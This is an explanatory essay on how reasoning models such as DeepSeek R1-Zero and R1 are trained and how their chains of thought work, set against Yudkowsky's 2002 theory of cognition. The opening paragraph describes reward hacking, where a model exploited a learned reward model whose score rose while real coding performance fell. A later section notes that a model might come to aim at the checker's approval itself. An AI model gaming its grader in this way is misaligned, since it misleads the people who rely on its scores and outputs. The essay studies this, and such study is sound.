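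A model in training will exploit weaknesses in whatever grades its work, which is called reward hacking. DeepSeek tried rewarding helpfulness with a reward model, a second network trained to predict which responses are better. The reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. Reward hacking is harder when a program compares the model's numerical answer with the correct one, so DeepSeek used fixed rules for reasoning problems and reward models only for general requests. The method therefore works best in mathematics, programming and other areas where a machine can check the answer.

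### The R1-Zero experiment

DeepSeek's cleanest test of the method was a model called R1-Zero. Developers usually train a base model on many good responses before they begin reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped this stage because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model could discover, and thought they often omit the checking and reconsidering that a model needs to learn.

The base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, had 671 billion weights and was trained to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text. A short template required it to write its reasoning first and then its answer, each between its own pair of tags, but set no rules for the reasoning itself. The model received a second reward for using the tags correctly. When every chain in a group did so, they all received the same reward for it, so this reward had no effect on the advantage.

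Each training step used 32 problems with 16 chains each, so the 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million chains. The run took roughly 198 hours on 512 graphics processors, which would cost about $202,000 at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour. These figures exclude training the base model, which was a much larger job.

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong secondary-school students in which every answer is a number. The model's average score on a single attempt rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of sixteen sampled answers to each problem raised the score to 86.7 per cent. Both figures are well above the average human competitor's score. On MATH, a larger set of competition problems, accuracy rose most on the hardest problems, from about 55 to 90 per cent, while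 accuracy on the easier ones soon levelled off at 90 to 95 per cent.

DeepSeek tried to keep test questions out of the model's training data. It took its mathematical training problems from competitions held before 2023 and removed texts that shared a run of ten words or symbols with a test question. In mathematics alone, it removed about six million texts from the base model's data. DeepSeek acknowledges that this filter misses paraphrases, so some contamination is possible. But contamination of the base model's data can't easily explain a rise of 62 percentage points, because the base model was trained on that data and scored 15.6 per cent.

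The chains also grew steadily longer, from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although no reward depended on length. Longer chains presumably became more common because they reached the right answer more often. They also contained more checking and backtracking, including a much-quoted "aha moment". Their length depended partly on the limit the developers set, which was 32,768 tokens per response until step 8,200 and then doubled. *DeepSeek-R1* notes that length and accuracy both jumped at that point, so DeepSeek goes too far in attributing the growth solely to "intrinsic adaptation".

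Responses do not always grow steadily longer during such training. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) survey studies that followed the training closely and describe two stages. Responses first get shorter while the model quickly picks up basic skills, then get longer as it slowly learns to link those skills into plans.

### From R1-Zero to R1

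R1-Zero's chains of thought were hard to read, and a single chain could mix English and Chinese. The model was also weak at writing and general questions. DeepSeek therefore trained R1, the model it released for general use, in four stages from the same base model.

1. The team collected thousands of R1-Zero's successful chains. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same way, and people checked the results. The base model then learned to imitate them.
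2. Reinforcement learning followed as before, with an extra reward for staying in one language. A test on a smaller model suggested that this reward slightly reduced performance at coding.
3. The team sampled chains from the result and kept about 600,000 correct and readable examples. It added 200,000 on writing, factual questions and other tasks, and again trained the base model to imitate them.
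4. A final round of reinforcement learning combined checked answers with learned judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

These stages changed the style of R1's responses much more than its mathematical ability. R1-Zero scored 77.9 per cent on the AIME. The score fell to 59.0 after the first stage and recovered to 79.8 by the end. On a Chinese mathematics olympiad, R1 scored 78.8 per cent, below R1-Zero's 88.1. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general responses judged by another model, the score rose from 24.7 to 87.6.

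DeepSeek chose first-person examples for the first stage of R1's training because users find them more engaging. R1 writes "I" much more often than R1-Zero, which tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. The team warns that R1's vivid style mainly reflects DeepSeek's engineering and does not show that the model has acquired humanlike intelligence. R1's resemblance to a person talking to themselves is therefore poor evidence that it deliberates. R1-Zero's habits are better evidence because DeepSeek gave it no examples to imitate at this stage, although its base model had been trained on a great deal of human reasoning.

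### Did the training add new abilities?

The 62-point rise on the AIME could mean that R1-Zero learned to solve problems that were beyond the base model. It could also mean that R1-Zero learned to do reliably what the base model did only occasionally. The second possibility is easy to underestimate. If a model solves a problem on 5 per cent of its attempts, its single-attempt score for that problem is poor, yet the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is

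$$1 - 0.95^{64} \approx 96\%.$$

In 2025, Yue and colleagues gave base models and their reinforcement-trained versions many attempts at each problem. Hu and colleagues report that in this test the trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up when given many. Yue's group concluded that the training mostly makes a model more likely to give good answers it could already produce. Other studies support this conclusion, finding that models' answers become less varied after the training.

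However, a group led by Liu found that models produced solutions after reinforcement learning that the base model did not. Experiments on artificial reasoning tasks suggest a way to reconcile the results. When researchers first taught a model the separate basic skills a task needed, reinforcement learning taught it to combine them in new ways, but when they first taught it complete worked solutions, it generalised poorly.

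DeepSeek's own explanation is closer to Yue's. The base model's data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models. The team says this exposure let the base model produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. So for mathematics and code, much of the material for R1-Zero's reasoning came from text that people and other models had written. Reinforcement learning taught the model to use this material reliably, and perhaps to combine it in new ways.

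### Why written steps help

Writing out a chain of thought should help because of how language models are built. Nearly all are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Each layer does many operations in parallel, but the layers run one after another. The number of layers therefore limits how many operations can build on each other's results before the next token appears, however hard the problem is.

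Suppose a network has 60 layers, and a problem takes 500 operations that each need the result of the one before. If a layer can do only one such operation, the network can't finish before it has to produce a token. But it can write down an intermediate result. That token then enters at the bottom layer as part of the input, and the next pass can start from it. A chain of 500 tokens allows up to

$$500 \times 60 = 30{,}000$$

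layers of computation in sequence. The network also keeps some internal results from earlier tokens, but these can feed only into higher layers, so they don't lengthen the sequence. Only the written token goes back to the bottom.

Some problems that look sequential can be solved faster in parallel. Adding 500 numbers one at a time takes 499 steps, but a machine that adds pairs in parallel, then pairs of the sums, and so on, needs only nine rounds. The written steps matter most for problems with no such shortcut.

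Guhao Feng and colleagues made this precise in a theoretical analysis that Ku cites. They showed that chains of thought let transformers of limited depth solve problems they otherwise could not, such as evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. To answer directly, a transformer of fixed depth would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem, but a transformer of fixed size is enough if it writes out the steps. The claim about answering directly depends on a conjecture in complexity theory that most specialists believe but nobody has proved.

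The theorems establish what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, but training may not find those weights. Evidence from trained models still fits the explanation. According to Hu and colleagues, reasoning models use about as many of their layers as their base models do. They do better by writing more rather than by computing more deeply for each token. Whether a model could benefit as much from steps it doesn't write in words is a separate question.

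### Reasoning models since R1

In January 2026, Hu and colleagues still described the dominant recipe as imitation of good examples followed by reinforcement learning. The clearest changes since R1 are in what a model can do while it thinks and how much thinking users can ask for.

R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator. DeepSeek expected to fix this in its next version, because the training loop needs only a small change. The model writes a request, a program carries it out, and the result is added to the text before the model continues. The answer checker can still mark the final result. In April 2025 OpenAI announced that it had used reinforcement learning to teach its o3 model how and when to use tools. Training a model to act as an agent on longer tasks, taking many such actions in a row, works the same way but is slower. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software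 engineering because each attempt took so long to evaluate. On a test of repairing real software, R1 scored 49.2 per cent, against 42.0 for DeepSeek's ordinary chat model.

R1 also adjusted the length of its output on its own, using fewer tokens on easy problems than on hard ones, though it still sometimes wrote far too much for a simple question. Users can control this in later models. Ku describes a GPT-5 setting that adjusts how much the model reasons, and users can turn off the thinking phase in both GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

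GPT-5 discards its chain of thought once the answer is finished, while Claude Opus 4 can carry its chain into the next turn of a conversation in encrypted form. Users of both models see only a summary of the chain. The companies don't disclose the number of weights either, so outsiders can't tell how far the newest training methods depart from DeepSeek's.

### How much does the thinking phase add?

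Researchers can measure what thinking contributes by turning it off. Ku gave GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT), an American entrance exam that tests logical reasoning and reading comprehension. One set had 77 questions from an exam released after both models' training data ended. The other had 1,037 older questions. Its larger size makes the statistics more reliable, but the models might have seen some of the questions before.

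| Questions | Model | Correct with thinking | Correct without | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 77 new | GPT-5 | 98.7% | 93.5% | 5.2 |
| 77 new | Claude Opus 4 | 98.7% | 90.9% | 7.8 |
| 1,037 older | GPT-5 | 98.8% | 95.5% | 3.4 |
| 1,037 older | Claude Opus 4 | 97.9% | 95.4% | 2.5 |

All the differences are statistically significant except GPT-5's on the new questions, which rests on just four answers. The differences look small because both models already scored close to perfect without thinking. On the older questions, thinking cut GPT-5's error rate from 4.5 to 1.2 per cent and Claude's from 4.6 to 2.1 per cent. Thinking rarely did harm. GPT-5 got 38 questions right only with thinking and 3 only without it.

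The benefit was greatest on tasks where one would expect written steps to help. Claude gained 3.9 points on logical reasoning but only 0.2 on reading comprehension. GPT-5's gains were closer together, at 3.8 and 2.7 points.

These figures probably understate the value of written reasoning. The prompt simply asked for the answer, so a model with thinking switched off could still work through the problem in its visible response. Both versions also shared the same weights, so any lasting improvement from earlier training on long chains would have helped both. Harder problems also leave much more room for improvement. On the AIME, DeepSeek's chat model scored 39.2 per cent and R1 scored 79.8, though that gap reflects differences in training as well as the effect of thinking.

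Ku also tested two small models that had learned to imitate R1's chains. R1 got 98.7 per cent of the new LSAT questions right. The small models wrote full chains in the same format but scored only 55.8 and 53.2 per cent. One question depended on an unstated assumption about playing cards and paper currency, which R1 identified. The smaller of the two models wrote a fluent chain of thought but missed the assumption and chose the wrong answer.

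## Where does the next step in a chain come from?

In Yudkowsky's theory, sequiturs suggest thoughts and verifiers check them, so many suggestions never become thoughts. A reasoning model has no separate parts for these two jobs. It picks each token at random according to the network's probabilities, and the tokens it doesn't pick have no further effect.

### One continuation at a time

The draw involves a little selection of its own. People who run a model often sharpen the probabilities first, using a setting called temperature. It raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose that after a line of algebra the next token will be "So" with a probability of 90 per cent and "Wait" with 10 per cent. At the common setting of $T = 0.6$, the probability of "Wait" falls to

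$$\frac{0.1^{1/0.6}}{0.1^{1/0.6} + 0.9^{1/0.6}} \approx 2.5\%.$$

A second common setting keeps only the most likely tokens, adding them in order until their combined probability reaches 95 per cent. When it is applied after the first setting, it removes "Wait" completely.

Both settings favour whatever was already likely, whereas Yudkowsky's verifiers would sometimes favour a match because it is rare. The verifiers would also compare a suggestion with the current imagery and any open question. In a language model, any such comparison has to happen inside the network while it computes the probabilities. One calculation produces both the suggestion and its rating, and only experiments can show whether the two can be separated.

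Most of the explicit selection happened earlier, in training, when the answer checker marked finished chains and the algorithm made the successful ones more likely. Unlike a verifier, the checker judged each chain as a whole, after the model had written it. This kind of selection is closer to the way Yudkowsky thought evolution had built the human verifiers.

A running model could still choose among candidates by writing down more than one. It might check a result and reject it, or abandon an approach and return to an earlier point. People can also run the model several times and choose among the finished chains.

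### The "aha moment", line by line

The most famous example of a model changing course is the "aha moment" that *DeepSeek-R1* prints from an intermediate version of R1-Zero. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x, \qquad a > 1.$$

| What the model wrote | Label from the 2002 theory | How well the label fits |
|---|---|---|
| A proposal to square both sides | A sequitur working back from the goal | Partly. The text contains no rival suggestion and no judgement of this one |
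| The equation $x^4 - 2ax^2 - x + (a^2 - a) = 0$ | A change to mental imagery | Fairly well, because later lines could build on it. But squaring can add false solutions, and written text does not update itself to exclude them |
| "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." | A verifier rejecting a thought | Badly. A verifier acts before a thought occurs, and the model had already written these lines. It names no error |
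| A proposal to re-evaluate step by step | A question | Well enough. It changes what follows, which was Yudkowsky's test for a real question |
| The original equation again, with both sides squared | The first sequitur again | Badly. The step repeats earlier work, so a verifier should have kept it out |
| A remark that it "could square both sides again" | A suggestion | Best of all, since the wording presents the step as an option. The printed example stops before the model takes it |

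The equation in the second row was correct. It factors into

$$(x^2 + x + 1 - a)(x^2 - x - a) = 0,$$

and only one of its four roots solves the original problem, namely $x = (\sqrt{4a-3} - 1)/2$. With $a = 3$, for example, $x = 1$, and $\sqrt{3 - \sqrt{4}}$ is indeed 1. The model was therefore one factorisation away from the answer when it started again. There was a real danger at this point, because someone who adds up all four roots gets 0, which is wrong. The model may have been responding to that danger, but it doesn't mention it, and its second attempt begins in the same way as the first. The example shows a change of course without showing that the change helped.

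DeepSeek presents the moment as a turning point in training, marked by a sudden increase in the model's use of the word "wait". The word is a reasonable sign of reconsideration in these models. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a study of R1's chains, notes that "wait" and "alternatively" often introduce it. But a base model can already reflect in writing, without any reinforcement learning on checked answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled base models up to 2,048 times on the hardest questions of the 2024 AIME. They found long, correct chains in which the model reflected on its own steps. These were Qwen and Llama models rather than R1-Zero's own base model, so the finding does not show exactly what DeepSeek's training added.

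A model's performance may still improve suddenly during training. Studies that Hu and colleagues survey trace such jumps to the later stage of training, when a model learns to use planning words that link skills it already has. It can then solve problems that need several of those skills together. On this account, the jump in performance is real, although the phrases that accompany it appeared earlier.

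### Four habits and two base models

If training only strengthens what a model already does, then the base model's habits should affect how much it can learn. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, tested this with two base models of about three billion weights each, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B. They trained both on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player has to reach a target by combining given numbers with ordinary arithmetic. From 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, one can make

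$$(30 - 25 + 3) \times 4 = 32.$$

The two models started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60 per cent of the puzzles and Llama about 30 per cent.

The researchers then had a language model search the chains for four habits. Verification means checking a result, and backtracking means giving up an approach that has failed. Subgoal setting breaks the problem into smaller steps, while backward chaining works from the target towards the given numbers. Qwen showed all four habits more often than Llama before training, and as it improved, it verified and backtracked more. In the 2002 terms, verification and backtracking do a verifier's work on steps the model has already written, while subgoal setting and backward chaining produce new steps, as sequiturs do.

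Two models can differ in many ways, so Gandhi's group also changed the habits directly. They briefly trained Llama on example chains that showed these habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. When the examples included backtracking, Llama improved about as much as Qwen. When the examples were equally long but contained placeholder text, Llama stayed at 30 to 35 per cent, so length alone was not enough.

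Examples that displayed the habits but ended in wrong answers worked just as well as correct ones. The training algorithm uses an answer checker to identify right answers, so the examples don't have to be correct. But the checker can reward backtracking only if the model sometimes backtracks.

In the models that had seen all four habits, reinforcement learning then made backtracking and verification more common, and subgoal setting and backward chaining less common. The decline of backward chaining fits Yudkowsky's view of it as only one sequitur among many, but Countdown is a small puzzle where trying combinations and rejecting failures works well. The researchers expect other tasks to favour other habits.

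A model can pick up these habits from ordinary text. Gandhi's group examined 200,000 documents from collections of mathematical writing and found that verification and backtracking were uncommon even there. They then selected documents rich in the four habits, had a model rewrite them as worked solutions, and trained Llama on 8.3 million tokens of this material before reinforcement learning. Llama then caught up with Qwen, but it did not catch up when it was trained instead on the same amount of mathematics with few of the habits.

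However, a model's written habits are an imperfect guide to what it is doing. Early in training, Qwen would write that "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later it listed one combination after another until it reached the target. The model was still doing some selection, because it stopped at the right solution, but it no longer wrote the judgements down.

### Which sentences change the answer?

A habit can be common in successful chains even if most sentences that display it make no difference. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of individual sentences in 20 chains from a model with 14 billion weights that had learned to imitate R1. The chains averaged 144 sentences and came from ten difficult mathematics problems that the model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, with one successful and one failed chain for each problem.

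For each sentence, the researchers cut the chain just before it and had the model continue to an answer 100 times. They did the same with the sentence left in place. From the first set they kept only the continuations that began with a clearly different sentence, since a paraphrase would reveal little. If $P$ is the resulting distribution of answers without the sentence and $Q$ the distribution with it, the sentence's importance is

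$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{a} P(a) \ln \frac{P(a)}{Q(a)},$$

where the sum covers every answer $a$. The result is zero if the sentence makes no difference. If it changes the odds between two answers from 50:50 to 90:10, the result is about 0.51.

By this measure, the most important sentences were plans and expressions of doubt, including backtracking. Calculations had seemed most important in an older test, in which researchers interrupt the chain after each sentence and force the model to answer at once. A calculation changes that immediate answer, but an earlier decision may already have made the calculation almost inevitable. Calculations made up a third of all sentences, and plans and doubts together made up slightly less.

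In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first arrived at 20. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. Over sentences 6 to 12 of its reasoning, the model's chance of eventually reaching the right answer declined. In sentence 13 it began converting the number to decimal, and the chance rose sharply. The conversion gave 419,430, which has 19 binary digits. The model wrote that this conflicted with its first answer, rechecked both calculations, and explained that leading zeros don't count.

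This example fits the 2002 theory much better than the "aha moment" does. Two results conflict, the conflict becomes the subject, and the chain stays on it until an explanation appears. The researchers also tested whether these sentences depended on one another by preventing later tokens from drawing on a chosen sentence. Blocking sentence 12, in which the model decides to recheck its answer of 20, had especially strong effects on the sentences that report and explain the conflict.

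The resampling also shows candidate thoughts, the many other sentences the model could have written at sentence 13. Most of them were less likely to lead to 19. Yudkowsky's verifiers would have compared some of these candidates before one became a thought. In the original run the model drew one sentence and continued, and the researchers compared the candidates afterwards by running it a hundred times.

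The network draws on some of its past sentences more than others. An attention head is a component of a transformer that determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. Bogdan and colleagues found heads that concentrate on a few sentences far back in the chain, mostly plans, doubts and checks. Switching off these heads reduced accuracy more than switching off random ones. Their role resembles that of attention in Yudkowsky's theory.

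However, the sentences that received the most attention were only slightly more likely to be influential (the average correlation was 0.22), and a sentence's position in the chain also affected how much attention it got. The group calls its work preliminary. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) gives it some support. That paper used the same attention measure on a smaller model that imitates R1 and also found many planning and self-reflective sentences among those that received the most attention.

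### Choosing among finished chains

The clearest form of selection after training is to run several chains in parallel and take the most common answer, which improved R1-Zero's AIME score. But each chain is generated independently, and the vote counts only the final answers. If 40 per cent of the chains reach the right answer, it wins when the wrong answers are scattered but loses when the other 60 per cent all make the same mistake. In that case, running more chains makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

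A framework called Tree of Thoughts is closer to the 2002 design. *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models* (Wei and Kim, 2026) describes it as exploring a branching set of intermediate thoughts and pruning the unpromising ones. Suggestion and selection are separate here, and selection happens before a chain is complete. But people build this search around the model, and a reasoning model doesn't ordinarily use it to write a chain.

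Parallel attempts can also be used to measure what a model can produce. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Since even a rare success becomes likely over many attempts, a model with poor average results can overtake a better one as $k$ grows. For example, a base model might solve each of ten problems on 5 per cent of its attempts, but after training solve seven of them on 90 per cent of attempts and never solve the other three.

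| Attempts allowed | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 63% |
| 8 | 34% | 70% |
| 64 | 96% | 70% |

This is an exaggerated version of the crossover that Yue and colleagues found between base models and their reinforcement-trained versions. One trained model led by nearly 30 percentage points on a single attempt, but the base models overtook the trained ones on every mathematics test when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, the base version of a 32-billion-weight model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

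With so many attempts, a base model might guess a number correctly, so the researchers read the chains behind the rarest successes. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, they checked 25 questions that the base model had solved, but less than 5 per cent of the time. It had produced at least one sound chain for 24 of them, and the trained model had done so for 23 of its own 25. The AIME sample was much smaller, but most of its questions also had at least one sound chain. Yue's group also found that the trained models' chains were already fairly probable under the base models, which supports its view that the training adds no new kinds of reasoning.

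Solving a problem also requires identifying the right answer, which pass@k doesn't measure. In this test, an answer checker does that by checking all 128 answers. In Yudkowsky's terms, the experiment shows that base models can supply the suggestions if something else does the selecting. Reinforcement learning builds much of that selection into the model during training, so one attempt is usually enough.

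Training also makes some suggestions too rare to appear. Yue's group found that the number of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell as training continued. Yudkowsky's design would avoid this loss, because the sequitur can still make a suggestion again after the verifier rejects it.

The strongest reply comes from the experiments in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine basic skills, because a combination of familiar steps can still be a new ability. Hu and colleagues also report that, after the training, a larger share of the models' remaining mistakes were failures in the basic skills themselves, which suggests that the models had become better at combining them.

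The size of the training runs also matters. Yue's mathematics models had at most 32 billion weights, and some had trained only on standard problem sets. Yue's group suggests that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might produce new reasoning. The dispute was still open in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answered Yue's question in its title.

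### Knowing how and knowing when

If base models can already take the steps, training might mainly teach them when to take each one. Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues tested this in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) by building hybrids of a base model and its trained version. They sorted the sentences in the trained model's chains into 5 to 15 categories based on the network's internal activity. For each category, they then found a vector (a list of numbers) that pushes the base model towards that kind of step when added to its internal activity.

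In the hybrid, the base model writes the text while the trained model runs alongside it. When the two models would choose different next tokens, the trained model's internal activity determines which vector to add. Otherwise, the base model continues without one. The trained model therefore determines when a certain kind of step is due, and the base model has to produce that step.

The researchers measured how much of the difference in performance the hybrid recovers:

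$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{hybrid} - \text{base}}{\text{trained} - \text{base}}.$$

If the base model scores 40 per cent, the trained model 80 and the hybrid 70, the hybrid recovers 75 per cent of the gain from training. For four models trained purely by reinforcement learning, recovery averaged about 76 per cent over three sets of mathematics problems, although the hybrids adjusted only 5 to 12 per cent of the tokens. For four models that had learned by imitating R1, the average was 11 per cent. Venhoff's group infers that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use the kinds of step it already has, while imitation gives it new ones. Yue's group had similarly found that imitating a stronger model can expand the range of problems a model can solve.

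This is the best evidence that suggestion and selection are separate in a reasoning model. The base model's ability to carry out a kind of step works like a set of sequiturs. The trained ability to select when to use each kind does part of a verifier's job, because it favours steps that suit the current state of the problem. Yudkowsky's account of resonance lacked a rule for making such choices, and reinforcement learning appears to find a usable one without anyone writing it. Still, the trained model chooses a kind of step before the base model writes it, whereas Yudkowsky's verifiers would judge several finished suggestions.

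The separation is also less clean than the title suggests. The hybrid uses the trained model at every token, and the researchers fitted the vectors by having the base model predict the trained model's next token wherever the two disagreed. Some of the "how" could therefore come from the trained model. The researchers argue persuasively that so few vectors can't store whole solutions, but roughly a quarter of the improvement remains unexplained. The result also concerns particular models. The model in *Thought Anchors* learned by imitation, so its influential plans and doubts may come more from R1's example than from abilities its base model already had.

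### Learning to turn back

Backtracking shows why the training method matters. A textbook solution normally leads straight to the answer, so a model that imitates it gets no examples of backing out of a dead end. Wei and Kim proved a version of this for a simplified model of reasoning as a search through a maze.

The maze has a fork with $W$ branches, one of which leads to the target. Each branch contains $K$ stages in a row, and at every stage $L$ parallel paths connect the same two points. The "language model" is a table of probabilities for the next move, given the previous move. After basic training, it selects at random from the possible moves.

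When this model learns only from shortest routes, it comes to always continue forwards when heading into a branch. But the routes contain no retreats, so the probabilities for moving back out don't change. At the entrance to a stage, a retreating model has one path onward towards the fork and $L$ paths back into the stage it has just left. With $L = 5$, it continues retreating only one time in six. Otherwise it turns round, and it now runs all the way to the dead end and has to start again.

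Reinforcement learning corrects this, even though the reward depends only on whether the model reaches the target and how long it takes. The model's own failed searches include retreats, and those that waste fewer moves earn more reward. At first, the training signal is ambiguous in the middle of a branch, because a model facing backwards may be leaving a dead end or may have turned round too early. As the model stops turning round on the way in, the ambiguity disappears and it learns to retreat consistently.

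Wei and Kim show that the search time after this training grows in proportion to $WK$, compared with $WL^K$ after imitation. In their simulation, with 15 branches, 15 stages and 5 parallel paths, the trained model needed about 900 moves on average. By comparison,

$$L^K = 5^{15} \approx 30 \text{ billion}.$$

An outside program that prevents the model from repeating a move removes most of this gap, but the imitating model still takes about $L$ times as long.

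The result partly agrees with Yue's and Venhoff's findings, since the base model can already retreat and reinforcement learning makes it do so reliably. But the maze leaves out a great deal. Its model is not told which target to look for, and each move depends only on the last one, whereas a reasoning model can use its whole chain. The comparison with imitation also assumes perfect examples. Wei and Kim prove that imitation works much better when the examples include retreats. A model that learns from the reinforcement-trained model's searches becomes equally efficient, which helps explain why small models can learn to backtrack by imitating R1's chains.

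## What keeps a chain of thought directed at its goal?

Backing out of a dead end helps only if the search has a target. Wei and Kim's maze model had no information about its target, but a reasoning model does, because the prompt states the task. The model then has to stay on that task, possibly for thousands of tokens. In Yudkowsky's theory, an open question helps with this by attracting relevant thoughts, and intermediate aims are worth pursuing only to the extent that the mind expects them to lead to the final goal.

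### How a subgoal gets its value

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky calls a mind that follows this rule a "causal goal system". A subgoal in such a system keeps its value only while the prediction behind it holds and the final goal is still desirable.

Suppose someone wants to get into a locked shed, which is worth 100 to them. They need a key, a locksmith could cut one, and the locksmith is in town. They think that a key would open the shed 90 per cent of the time, that a visit to the locksmith would produce a key 80 per cent of the time, and that a drive to town would find the locksmith open half the time. If they have no other way in, and the costs are negligible, the three subgoals are worth

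$$\text{key: } 0.9 \times 100 = 90, \qquad \text{visit: } 0.8 \times 90 = 72, \qquad \text{drive: } 0.5 \times 72 = 36.$$

If a neighbour then opens the shed, all three values fall to zero at once, and the person has no reason to get in the car.

An action passes down the chain only the difference it makes. In Yudkowsky's example, doing A is worth 23.75 and not doing it is worth 8.94, so A passes on 14.81. An event with an 83 per cent chance of leading to A is therefore worth $0.83 \times 14.81 \approx 12.29$. If one of A's consequences becomes less desirable and A is now worth only 19, the event's value drops to about 8.35. He thought that people do the same job less exactly, using rough feelings about how likely and how desirable things are instead of calculations.

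Value can also fail to pass down, as with the bus that reaches the station after the train has left. In the 2002 paper's general form of this case, B leads to C, and C usually leads to D, but B produces a special kind of C that doesn't. Say the locksmith can only copy an old spare key, and someone has changed the lock since. The visit still produces a key, but not one that opens the shed. If B can lead to D only through C, its correct value is

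$$V(B) = P(C \mid B) \times P(D \mid B \text{ and } C) \times V(D).$$

Multiplying down the chain, as above, replaces the middle term with $P(D \mid C)$, the chance that a key in general will work. For the copied spare, the middle term is 0 rather than 0.9, so the visit is worth nothing. Yudkowsky fixes this by describing the subgoal more narrowly, as "a key to the new lock".

### The prompt and the reward

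A reasoning model gets its task as words in the prompt, and the network can draw on those words at every later token. Nobody built a causal goal system into these models. The reward only adjusts the weights during training. The model does not read it while writing, and there is no reward in ordinary use.

Training therefore produces dispositions, which need not include a goal of getting reward. A model might check its arithmetic simply because chains that included checks tended to succeed. It might instead have learned to represent a correct answer as its goal and to choose steps that lead there, or it might represent the answer checker's approval as its goal. As long as these possibilities produce the same answers, they earn the same reward, so the training can't distinguish between them.

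Yudkowsky described the same gap in evolution. The sex drive spread because it led to reproduction, but people don't want sex as a means of reproducing, which is why they use contraception. He called the human goal system a "godawful mess" and did not want AI to inherit its faults. Reinforcement learning resembles evolution in that it selects dispositions by their results.

He also distinguished goal-oriented behaviour from goal-oriented cognition. A thermostat shows goal-oriented behaviour when it steers a room towards a temperature. Goal-oriented cognition requires mental images of the actual and desired states, and choosing actions predicted to lead from the first to the second.

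An observer can partly tell these apart from the outside. Yudkowsky imagines an adding machine that finds the number 62 and adds 5, making 67. It may add 5 to everything. But if it then adds 4 to 63 and 2 to 65, it is evidently steering towards 67, and if it has anything like neurons, one might suspect that it represents 67 internally. Researchers can test a language model in a similar way, by changing its circumstances and seeing whether its steps adapt.

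### Leaving a good approach too early

A model can keep to its task but drop a promising approach before following it through. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call this underthinking in *Thoughts Are All Over the Place*. They used a language model to divide chains from R1 and another reasoning model, QwQ-32B-Preview, at the points where the approach really changed, often marked by "alternatively". On average, wrong responses were more than three times as long as right ones and changed approach about five times as often.

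This could just mean that hard problems cause both switching and mistakes. So the researchers had two smaller models judge whether each abandoned approach would have led to the right answer. Over 70 per cent of the wrong responses contained at least one approach that passed. They then gave each wrong response an underthinking score,

$$\text{underthinking} = \frac{\text{tokens written after the first sound approach}}{\text{all tokens in the response}},$$

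and averaged the scores. A response with no sound approach scores zero. In one example, QwQ tried 25 approaches over 7,681 tokens and ended with a guess. Its first approach was sound and had ended after 411 tokens. The other 7,270 counted as wasted, so the response scored $7270/7681 \approx 0.946$. R1's average was 37.0 per cent on the 2024 AIME and 65.4 per cent on the hardest problems in MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

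These scores depend heavily on the judges, who knew the correct answer. In a test on 90 approaches, they wrongly passed about 18 per cent of the unsound ones. If their errors are independent, a response with ten hopeless approaches has a

$$1 - 0.818^{10} \approx 87\%$$

chance of containing at least one that passes. The 70 per cent figure could therefore be much too high. An approach may also look promising to a judge who knows the answer when the model had no good reason to prefer it.

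Wang and colleagues got better evidence by intervening. For the first 600 tokens of each approach, they subtracted 3 from the network's score for words that signal a switch to another approach. This multiplies the odds of such a word by $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$, so a 20 per cent chance of "alternatively" becomes about 1.2 per cent. Accuracy rose in every case they report.

| Test | Model | Switching words per response | Accuracy |
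|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | QwQ-32B-Preview | 16.1 → 13.9 | 38.3% → 44.1% |
| AIME 2024 | A 32-billion-weight model that imitates R1 | 8.2 → 4.5 | 61.4% → 64.1% |
| AIME 2024 | R1 | 13.8 → 5.7 | 73.8% → 74.8% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | QwQ-32B-Preview | 21.1 → 7.3 | 57.6% → 59.1% |
| MATH500, hardest problems | QwQ-32B-Preview | 12.6 → 5.7 | 83.1% → 83.7% |

Some of the switching was evidently harmful, since reducing it helped. But the largest gain came where switching fell least. R1 gained only one point when more than half of its switching words disappeared, so most of its switches on these problems probably did little harm. A causal goal system would leave an approach when its predicted chance of success fell below that of an alternative, and these models seem to follow that rule only loosely.

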